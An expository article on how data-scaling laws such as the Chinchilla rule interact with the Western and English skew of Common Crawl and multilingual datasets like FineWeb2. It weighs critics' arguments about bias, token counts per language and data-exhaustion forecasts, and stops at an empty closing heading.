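# Data-scaling laws and multilingual models' dependence on Western web text

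## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer from the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a sentence about what a bad student used to skip. The model should rate "class" as a likely next word, "rope" as unlikely and "clamoring" as close to impossible. Chatbots, translation services and content-moderation systems all use these predictions. A multilingual model learns from dozens or hundreds of languages at once, and its builders hope that what it learns from languages with plenty of text will help it in languages with little.

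Most of the text used to train multilingual models comes from the web, where English far outweighs any other language. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and its computing budget. Critics argue that builders who follow these laws need enormous amounts of text, so they take whatever the web has. Because the web is mostly Western, the critics say, the models come out Western too, even when they answer in Hindi. "Western" here covers Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

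### Basic terms

Language models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers measure training data in tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, gives a reported figure of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model's size is the count of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

Training changes a model's parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, one quarter gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Because the loss is an average, it depends on whose text is included. A model can reach a low overall loss and still predict Amharic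 badly if the test text contains hardly any Amharic.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for ordinary models, C ≈ 6NT, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes. A model with one billion parameters trained on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and doubling the amount of text doubles the compute. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Because T includes repeated tokens, a second epoch takes as much compute as training on the same amount of new text.

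Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general text. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences and reasoning problems. The argument about web text concerns pretraining, but post-training can change how a model answers, so a skew in the pretraining text may not reach the user in its original form.

"Low-resource language" is the least clearly defined of these terms. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 research papers that use it and finds no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but researchers most often meant a lack of labelled examples, which people have annotated for a particular task. Pretraining needs no labels, so the shortage that matters for it is of digital text. The amount of digital text in a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Quechua, for example,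 has millions of speakers and is still low-resource.

### Four steps from English methods to Western models

*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) contains the most compact form of the argument. NLP is natural language processing, the research field that produced language models. The paper uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlived the colonial governments that created them. Most of the paper is about the field as a whole, including who publishes, who owns the hardware and which languages get studied. A short passage on multilingual models makes the argument in four steps.

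1. Researchers who want a multilingual system usually adopt algorithms that others developed for English, where data is plentiful.
2. Those algorithms need far more text than any human being takes in, and each new level of performance seems to require exponentially more of it.
3. To find that much, builders often sample as much text as they can from the internet.
4. Internet text over-represents Western European languages, English above all, relative to their share of the world's population. Multilingual models therefore lean towards Western, and especially American, values and phrasing.

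The word "exponentially" in the second step follows from the scaling laws. When error falls as a power of the amount of data, each further cut in error by the same proportion requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

The fourth step needs a historical explanation, because the internet's users are no longer mainly Western. By Held and colleagues' own figures, 80.5 percent of them live outside Europe and the British settler states. But web text accumulates, and people who came online early had years to add to it. Existing sites in a language also attract its speakers, some of whom go on to write more. Early software handled non-Latin scripts so poorly that speakers of many languages had to write them in Latin letters. On this account, the skew comes from accumulated text, and new users dilute it slowly.

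The authors believe the tests make the problem worse because they fail to show the skew. Eight of the twelve tasks in XTREME and XTREME-R, a widely used pair of multilingual benchmarks, rely on data that people or machines translated from English. A model with an American frame of reference isn't penalized on questions that share that frame, and may even score higher on them.

The argument describes a tendency, so a few model developers who did not increase their use of Western data would not refute it. The authors write that data requirements "influence researchers to sample increasing amounts of Western data", not that they force researchers to do so, and they qualify the steps leading up to that sentence with "usually", "often" and "seems". The verb "influence" also suits their method, actor-network theory, a sociological approach that traces how people and technical objects affect one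 another. In such an analysis, a dataset or a chip can affect a researcher's decision without determining it.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) had made the related argument two years earlier that a training set's size does not guarantee its diversity. It supports this by tracing how web text gets from the writer to the training set. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Web crawls are also less likely to include blogs with few incoming links. The builders of one large English corpus removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which excludes pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. Bender and colleagues conclude that every stage favours people who already dominate the discussion.

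Most of Bender and colleagues' examples are English and American, so their argument holds even where no second language is involved. They argue that a large dataset may not be diverse. This is logically weaker than the 2023 argument by Held and colleagues, who add that the need for large datasets helps to cause the dependence on Western text. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A random tenth of the same web pages would have the same proportion of Western text as the whole, so a builder who needed less text but sampled in the same way would end up with a smaller dataset that was just as Western.

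### Language, place and values

The fourth step has a gap because it starts with a count of languages and ends with a claim about values. A text can be Western in its language, in where it was written, or in its subjects and underlying values. These often go together, which makes the argument plausible, but a text can be Western in one of these ways and not in another.

*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) describes XQuAD as a reading test of 240 passages from English Wikipedia, with 1,190 questions, which professional translators put into ten languages including Hindi. Held and colleagues sorted the 47 articles behind the passages by region. Thirteen are mainly about North America and eleven about Europe, while Africa, Latin America and the Middle East get one each. Seventeen, such as the article on oxygen, have no particular location. One of the North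 American articles is about Super Bowl 50, the 2016 American football final. Its Hindi version, with the names transliterated, counts as Hindi in any tally of languages, but the subject is still American, and so is the judgement that it is worth a reading test. Developers who translate English pages for training get the same result on a larger scale.

Religious texts are a harder case. They make up much of the available writing in many low-resource languages, and Held and colleagues, following earlier critics, point out the texts' ties to colonial missions. On this view, the texts express foreign values in a local language. Readers whose families have used such a text for generations might well disagree. Counting tokens cannot settle this question, or most others about whether a text is Western in the third sense.

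Sometimes the problem is dependence on English in particular. Nicholas and Bhatia worry that a multilingual model will link the word for "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, *uso*, can be an insult. Basque is spoken in Spain and France, so English associations can be wrong even for another Western language. Models can also perform worse in a language on questions that require no local knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found no reliable evidence that larger open models narrow the gap between English and original-language accuracy, even on questions with no regional content.

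English written outside the West is the reverse of the Hindi football article. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) trained 255 models on three standard datasets and tested how well they predicted written English from different countries. (William Held and Diyi Yang also worked on the 2023 paper.) Every national variety became easier to predict as compute increased, but the gap with American English narrowed slightly for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. In the models trained on one of the datasets, Nigerian and Singaporean English began within a point of each other; at the largest compute budget, Singaporean English trailed American English by about 2 percent and Nigerian English by about 5. Varieties from countries with more English speakers online tended to do better.

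The researchers then varied model size and the amount of text separately. Enlarging the model alone shifted the gaps much as before, while adding text alone improved results for all the varieties but left the gaps unchanged. This counts against the quantity of data itself as the explanation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, uses the result to suggest that data may not be the main cause of such disparities, though I would not rely on it too heavily.

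The largest budget was 10²⁰ operations, far smaller than that of any current public model. The test measures how predictable a text is, which is little evidence about values. A builder who follows the scaling laws enlarges the model and the dataset together, and Nigerian English fell behind under that combination.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On a strong reading, the 2023 argument is that nobody can build a competitive multilingual model without using nearly all available web text, including the Western text that makes up most of it. One valid counterexample would refute this. The model would have to match others of its size on tests in the same languages, without training on text another model wrote or starting from another model's parameters, since either would make it depend indirectly on the web pages used to train that other model.

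The weak reading is that web text takes the fewest resources to reach a given quality. Builders could use other sources, but they would need more money, compute or working hours from people who know the languages. A single good model built that way would not refute this claim. Refuting it would take an alternative that reaches the same quality, across many languages, with no more resources than builders now spend on downloading and filtering the web. A series of successes that all depended on public grants or years of volunteer work would support the claim.

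If the strong reading is right, money alone cannot help until researchers invent better methods. If only the weak reading is right, a government or foundation that cares enough about a language could pay for the alternative now. The authors' word "influence" fits the weak reading better, although their line about exponentially growing data needs points toward the strong one.

Held and colleagues' remedy assumes that the need for so much data comes from current methods and that researchers can reduce it. They call for methods that learn from less text, so that curators can design a dataset around the values of the community it is meant for. Today, curators mostly try to reduce the biases in text taken from the web. Bender and colleagues had already proposed that researchers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. Both proposals would reduce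 the text to an amount that people can examine, but its composition would change only if they then chose different text.

Held and colleagues do not expect efficient methods to be enough. Many of the people who might choose the training data lack the hardware to train a model on it. More than half of recent natural language processing papers that mention using graphics processors, the chips on which most training runs, come from China and the United States. Some communities also do not want digital archives of their languages, especially archives controlled by an outside power, and Held and colleagues want researchers to ask about this before collecting anything.

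## The Chinchilla law: how much text a model is said to need

The second step in Held and colleagues' argument, that current methods need enormous amounts of text, depends on scaling laws. The first influential scaling laws gave developers little reason to collect more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power of model size, dataset size and compute, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters lowered it by only about 5 percent. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that a developer with a growing compute budget should put most of the increase into a larger model rather than more text. By their estimate, the best amount of text grows as compute to the power of 0.27,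 so a thousandfold increase in compute needs only about 6.5 times as much text.

Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same amount for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter for both models.

Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that as compute increases, the model and the dataset should grow at the same rate. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply each by about 3.2. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a thousandfold increase in compute requires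 about 32 times the text.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. Those losses were higher than if the run had been planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. Most of their models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to the models' small size and to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small model.

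DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which is four times the size of Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

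### The formula and the 20-to-1 rule

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because even the best possible model cannot predict every word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The researchers obtained the five constants by fitting the curve to their measured losses.

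The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's figures, then refitted the formula. One of the original authors confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 for publication made the fit worse.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
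|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Extra text needed to halve the data term | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |

The best ratio of tokens to parameters follows from the formula and the approximation C ≈ 6ND. With compute fixed, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the gain from the first change exactly offsets the harm from the second, and a little calculus gives the condition

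αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the refitted constants make the left side about 0.060. Solving for D gives 164 billion tokens, or 20.5 per parameter. For 70 billion parameters, the ratio is about 18. The ratio changes little with model size because α and β are almost equal, so builders round it to 20. This gives 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the ratio in two ways that do not use the formula, and both gave about 20.

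The rule has held up fairly well since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the rule still held. The rule is less certain for very large models. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The same constants show how much more text further gains require. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much text, which is about 12 times with the published β of 0.28 and under 7 times with the refitted exponent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.16 at 160 billion tokens, including 0.17 from the data term. Halving that term takes about 1.1 trillion tokens and lowers the loss to 2.07. Halving it again takes 7 trillion tokens and lowers the loss by only another 0.04. Held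 and colleagues were therefore right that each step needs a multiple of the text used before, but the multiple is only a little over half what the published constants implied. Changing β by one standard error in either direction moves the refitted multiple between about 6 and 7.4.

### Why builders train far past the rule

The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this is all it optimises. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits researchers on Meta's Llama models with shifting attention to the compute needed to run models. They trained small models on much more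 text than the rule recommends.

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for that larger model and 2.02 for the smaller one. Only the difference is of interest, because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's text. Meta used ten times as much text to get a model that has a slightly higher predicted loss but needs about a tenth as much compute to run.

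This matters for the critics' argument because, at that compute budget, the rule for compute-efficient training would not have required about nine-tenths of the text. The extra text went towards making the model cheap to run. A builder who only wanted the best model for the training budget could have stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens. Scaling laws are still involved, since builders use the same kind of formula to estimate the gain from the extra tokens.

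Some recent models go much further:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiple of the 20-to-1 amount | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | English training data |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 94 | over 5 percent of tokens; 8 percent in version 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 50 | over 140 languages supported |
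| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 187 | about 12 percent |
| Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 3,000 | 119 languages and dialects, shares undisclosed |

The Gemma count comes from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), and the SmolLM3 and Qwen3 figures come from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens for the previous Qwen generation and doubled that for Qwen3. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the rule gives 12 billion tokens. That model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, far outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so their formula may not predict well there. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that formulas fitted to models with a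 single ratio lose accuracy at other ratios. In one set of tests, the Chinchilla form explained 78 percent of the variation in loss at ratios not used to fit it, while Kaplan and colleagues' form explained 50 percent.

Many leading developers, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra, have not published the size of their training datasets. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated both models' datasets at around 13 trillion tokens, based on estimates of compute and an assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

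Language shares are harder to find than token totals. For Llama 3.1, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives a mix of 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) gives a lower multilingual share for the original Llama 3, over 5 percent spread across more than 30 languages. Eight percent of 15 trillion tokens is 1.2 trillion, more than seven times what the 20-to-1 rule gives for an 8-billion-parameter model. By that rule alone, Meta had enough multilingual text to train Llama 3.1 8B without any English. Such a model would surely have been worse at English, and perhaps at reasoning too, so this doesn't refute the strong reading, but it does show that the token requirement by itself is no reason to use mostly English.

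Text in languages other than English can still be Western. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists seven supported languages besides English: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. The first five began in Western Europe, although most speakers of Spanish and Portuguese now live in Latin America. SmolLM3 natively supports English and the same five, with some additional training on Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Alibaba lists many more languages for Qwen3, but without their shares of the training data, nobody outside the company can tell how many tokens each language got.

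### Whose text the formula counts

D is a count of tokens. The derivation assumes that they all come from one fixed distribution, or mix of sources, and that the loss is averaged over the same mix. For Chinchilla the mix was English web pages, books and news, plus some code. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a different web dataset and on code alone, and again found that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Since the rule works about as well for code as for English prose, it isn't specific to English. A developer with enough Hindi text could fit the same kind of curve to it, though the constants might differ.

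The pressure towards English that critics describe depends on both the 20-to-1 rule and a shortage of text in the target language. Suppose a language has two billion usable tokens. By the rule, that is enough for a model of 100 million parameters. A builder who wants 8 billion parameters is 158 billion tokens short, and can either repeat the text, which the formula does not cover, or add text in other languages, of which English is the easiest to find.

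Better data also lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, according to work on DeepSeek's first language models that Besiroglu and colleagues mention. Careful filtering might therefore reduce the shortage of text, at least for languages with enough pages to filter.

Averaging the loss across languages can also hide worse performance in those that make up little of the test set. If a test set is 95 percent English and a model's loss is 2.0 on the English and 3.0 on the rest, the average is 2.05. If further training lowers the English loss to 1.9 and raises the other to 3.5, the average falls to 1.98. A scaling chart would show an improvement, although the model has become much worse on the non-English text.

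Kaplan and colleagues had some evidence that gains carry over to other text. They tested their models on books, English Wikipedia and a broader web sample. The loss on each was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on WebText2 fell. If this held for every community's writing, no community would fall further behind, but it does not quite hold even within English. Held, Hall and colleagues' 2025 comparison found a widening gap for Nigerian English.

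*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) makes the most general version of this objection. Developers cannot directly observe how well a model serves its users, so they use a metric computed on a sample instead. The sample leaves people out, since large web datasets may contain nothing from communities with low literacy that rely on radio, or from people who go online mostly by phone and write little that a web crawler can reach. A metric averaged over everyone else can rise steadily whether or not these groups benefit.

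Their main concern is that people disagree about what counts as good output, and would still disagree if the sample included everyone. They cite research in India, where fairness depends on caste and religion, which measures based on American anti-discrimination law were not designed for. They argue that a larger dataset brings in more communities, and so more conflicts over which metric to use. Past some point, it is impossible to say whether a model has improved without specifying for whom.

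Parts of this argument don't match the published laws. Diaz and Madaio describe performance as rising superlinearly with data, but both laws show diminishing returns. Researchers who fit scaling laws also usually keep the test set fixed while the training set grows, so the number of groups represented in the metric does not grow with it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens of WebText2 as a test set. That choice strengthens the complaint about samples, because their main metric measured how well a model predicts pages that Reddit users liked. Diaz and Madaio trained no models, and the evidence so far supports the claim that groups gain unequally, which is milder than their title.

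The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) breaks down Alibaba's results by language family, showing differences that an overall average would hide. With its reasoning mode on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on Indo-European languages and 52.8 on Dravidian ones, the family that includes Tamil and Telugu. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 90.7 and 84.5. The gap shrank from about 17 points to 6, even though Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for all the Qwen3 models. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since scores near 100 leave little room for a gap, and the models may have had different post-training. Still, the smaller model had the wider gap, and small models are the ones that builders overtrain to save on running costs. The Indo-European score is itself an average over languages as different as English and Bengali.

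### When the text runs out

If datasets keep growing, model builders will eventually use all public text. In the first version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2026, as Fortune (2024) reported. The 2024 revision gives a median estimate of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI multiply the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page. This gives 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training and that developers can repeat it a few times, which brings the usable supply to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4 times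 a year. If developers overtrain models at five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, the date when training sets would use up the supply moves forward by about a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest models to stay closer to the recommended ratio, but every model in the table except Chinchilla is well beyond five times that ratio.

Later publications have mostly repeated the forecast. According to Data Stewards, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, still gives a range of 2026 to 2032. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that developers have already exhausted all human data for AI training. Disclosed dataset sizes don't support his claim either, since Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of Epoch's central estimate of 300 trillion. If a dataset of that size in early 2025 grew by a factor of 2.4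 each year, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027, close to the median forecast.

The estimate includes text in other languages, but the researchers are unsure how much of it they have captured. In Common Crawl, the public web archive they used to measure the average page, around 45 percent of pages are in English. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet puts the English share of web content at about 20 percent. Villalobos and colleagues accept that their methods may be biased towards the English-speaking world or the West, and that they may be missing growth elsewhere, where most new internet users live. They calculate that a true English share of 20 percent would make the total 2.25 times larger, which would not change their conclusions much. Demand is growing 2.4 times a year, so the larger total would delay the date by less than a year.

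The correction matters much more for multilingual models. If the amount of English stays the same and the total is 2.25 times larger, all of the additional text is in other languages, and the total amount of non-English text is more than three times what the Common Crawl share suggests. Model builders may not be able to get this text, however. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but they regard training on private messages as a grave violation of privacy.

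The forecast also treats all languages as one supply, so that text in one language can make up for a shortage in another. This is reasonable for predicting when the largest developers will run short. But a language with two billion tokens has only enough text for a model with 100 million parameters, and any larger model already depends on repeating that text or on text from other languages.

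## Common Crawl: where web text comes from and how builders sample it

Most developers of language models start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Few crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl's October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages, less than one percent of the 250 billion that Villalobos and colleagues used as the size of Google's index. Common Crawl describes each monthly release as a sample of the web, which it tries to make representative and diverse. The third step of Held and colleagues' argument is that builders sample as much internet text as they can, but builders who start from Common Crawl are sampling from pages it has already selected.

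### From archive to training set

To turn the archive into a multilingual dataset, builders have to sort the pages by language, remove duplicates and filter out junk. A small classifier predicts each page's language and gives a confidence score. Most of the filtering uses simple rules, such as rejecting pages that repeat the same words too often.

Facebook's CC-100, from 2020, covers about 100 languages. Its builders kept a page if the language classifier was at least 50 percent confident. Google's mC4 followed soon after, with 101 languages and a threshold of 70 percent. For MADLAD-400, in 2023, Google researchers started with 498 languages, read samples from each, and dropped 79.

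A fixed confidence threshold treats languages unequally, because a classifier gives lower scores to languages that have close relatives. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below the median confidence score but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili the best threshold was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65 percent of the pages the classifier had labelled as Swahili. The team, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, also adapted the filtering rules, because a rule about average word length that works for English would reject good pages in Chinese, where words have fewer characters, and in German, where they have more. The researchers trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting these limits.

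To remove copies, they grouped near-identical documents and kept one from each group. Pages that appeared only once or a huge number of times failed the quality filters more often than pages with a moderate number of copies, so the researchers then repeated documents from the best groups up to ten times. Models trained on the result did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested.

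FineWeb2 has about five billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. It leaves out English, which has its own dataset, FineWeb. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts FineWeb at over 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb2 at over 3 trillion words. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.9 billion documents in the two together, which leaves about 26 billion for English.

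English pages therefore made up about 40 percent of the documents that went into the two pipelines, by Penedo and colleagues' count, and about 84 percent of those that came out. The share probably rose mainly because of how the team removed duplicates, though FineWeb also covers an extra year of crawls. The team removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in other languages, but only within each monthly crawl in English, because they had found that removing them across crawls could harm the model. A builder who combines the two datasets gets about twice the English share of the original archive.

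### How Western the archive is

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages under each type of web address, grouping country domains such as .de and .jp by continent:

| Domain | 2018 (%) | Early 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 54.5 | 45.0 |
| Europe | 25.8 | 29.7 |
| of which Russia (.ru) | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Asia | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| South America | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| North America | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Oceania | 1.5 | 1.5 |
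| Africa | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| .org, .edu, government and other | 8.8 | 9.8 |

The table doesn't show what share of pages is Western, because .com isn't tied to a country. Most American sites use .com, which is why North America appears to have fewer pages than South America. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys websites, found English on only 67.5 percent of .com sites. "Europe" also includes non-Western countries. The six largest Western European domains (.de, .uk, .fr, .it, .nl and .es) account for 12.5 percent of all pages, well under half of the European total.

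There is little sign that the archive is becoming less Western. Excluding .ru, Europe's share rose from 19.8 to 25.1 percent, a bigger gain than those of Asia, Africa and South America combined. Africa's share rose by 0.2 percentage points in about eight years, and at that rate it would reach one percent around 2041.

Some of the changes come from the crawler rather than the web. European domains rose from 4.7 percent of pages in 2015 to 21.5 percent in 2017. In between, Common Crawl began finding new addresses itself, after a regular supply of donated ones had stopped. More oddly, the British share fell from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 0.8 percent in 2023, then returned to 2.1 percent a year later. Brazil and Australia show the same dip. Small differences between years therefore mean very little.

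Counting pages by language avoids the problem with .com, but Common Crawl's language detector covers only HTML pages and counts only the main language of each. It classifies around 45 percent of pages as English, the figure Villalobos and colleagues used. Penedo and colleagues got 40 percent using a different classifier, a stricter cut-off and many more crawls. Neither figure shows where a page's author lives.

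W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, but it counts a site with three pages the same as one with three million. W3Techs' yearly figures are also hard to believe. In *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, German falls by about two-thirds, from 5.6 percent of sites in 2018 to 2.0 percent in 2022, then climbs back to 5.9 percent by 2026. English moves the other way, peaking at 63.6 percent in 2022, so a series that starts that year shows a steep decline that may never have happened.

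W3Techs also gives each site a single language. Pimienta (2026), in *A Meta Conversation with AI*, considers this the main reason why W3Techs's figure for English is so much higher than the 20 percent from Pimienta's own group, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI). But the observatory's own numbers don't lower the share that far. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15 percent of sites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. A hundred sites would then have 160 language versions. If 49.5 of those sites have an English version, English makes up at least 31 percent of the versions.

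Missing Chinese sites could account for part of the remaining gap. W3Techs finds Chinese on only 1.3 percent of sites. *What languages does the web speak?*, a blog post from the web-data company Dataprovider, reports roughly 10 percent, though it still puts English at 51 percent.

The share in the archive matters more to a builder than the share on the web, because nobody can train on pages that Common Crawl did not copy. The documentation for the Swiss model *Apertus* lists FineWeb2's documents by language, and German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch make up 37 percent of them. If filtering removes similar proportions in every language, about six in ten of the archive's documents are in English or one of these six languages. Some of that text comes from Mexico, Brazil, India or Nigeria, so the Western share must be lower, but nobody can say by how much.

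Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign every document in FineWeb and FineWeb2 to a region using its web address, but succeeded for only 25.6 percent. English was the hardest to assign. Comparing their full results with an earlier run on a small English sample implies that only about 19 percent of English documents received a region. British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents, presumably because so many American pages are on .com. The labels are also rough. Even in the most reliable group, they matched the region the page declared only 41 percent of the time.

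Their results complicate the idea that English text is Western text. They found 66.5 million English documents from the Caribbean and only 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. Some of the English pages may have no connection to the Caribbean, since people register foreign domains for many reasons. But a builder who cut English to make a dataset less Western would also lose most of the Caribbean text.

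### How much text each language has

*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, reports FineWeb2's token counts in 13 languages, measured with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for that model. The counts for five of these languages appear below, with Penedo and colleagues' word counts and rounded estimates of the number of speakers, including second-language speakers.

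| Language | Tokens (billions) | Words (billions) | Tokens per word | Speakers (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1,005 | 589 | 1.7 | 250 | 2,400 |
| German | 407 | 262 | 1.6 | 130 | 2,000 |
| Indonesian | 102 | 60 | 1.7 | 250 | 240 |
| Bengali | 39 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 280 | 22 |
| Hindi | 25 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 600 | 19 |

In FineWeb2, Russian has more than a hundred times as many words per speaker as Hindi. The pattern also holds for smaller languages. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has 1.7 billion words, while Gujarati, with around 60 million speakers, has 0.9 billion. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* describes the same gap for languages of low- and middle-income countries generally. The gap tracks wealth more closely than whether a language is Western, since Russian, Chinese and Japanese are three of the five largest languages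 in FineWeb2.

Token counts can also be misleading. Bengali has about 50% more tokens than Hindi, but fewer documents and only slightly more than half as many words, because the tokenizer splits the average Bengali word into about six tokens and the average Hindi word into about two. A Bengali dataset can therefore look adequate under the 20-to-1 rule while containing far less text than a German dataset with the same number of tokens.

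In FineWeb2, only seven of the 13 languages have the 160 billion tokens that the rule gives for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Portuguese barely reaches that number. FineWeb2 alone is too small for the other six: Hindi, Bengali, Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

### Changing the mix

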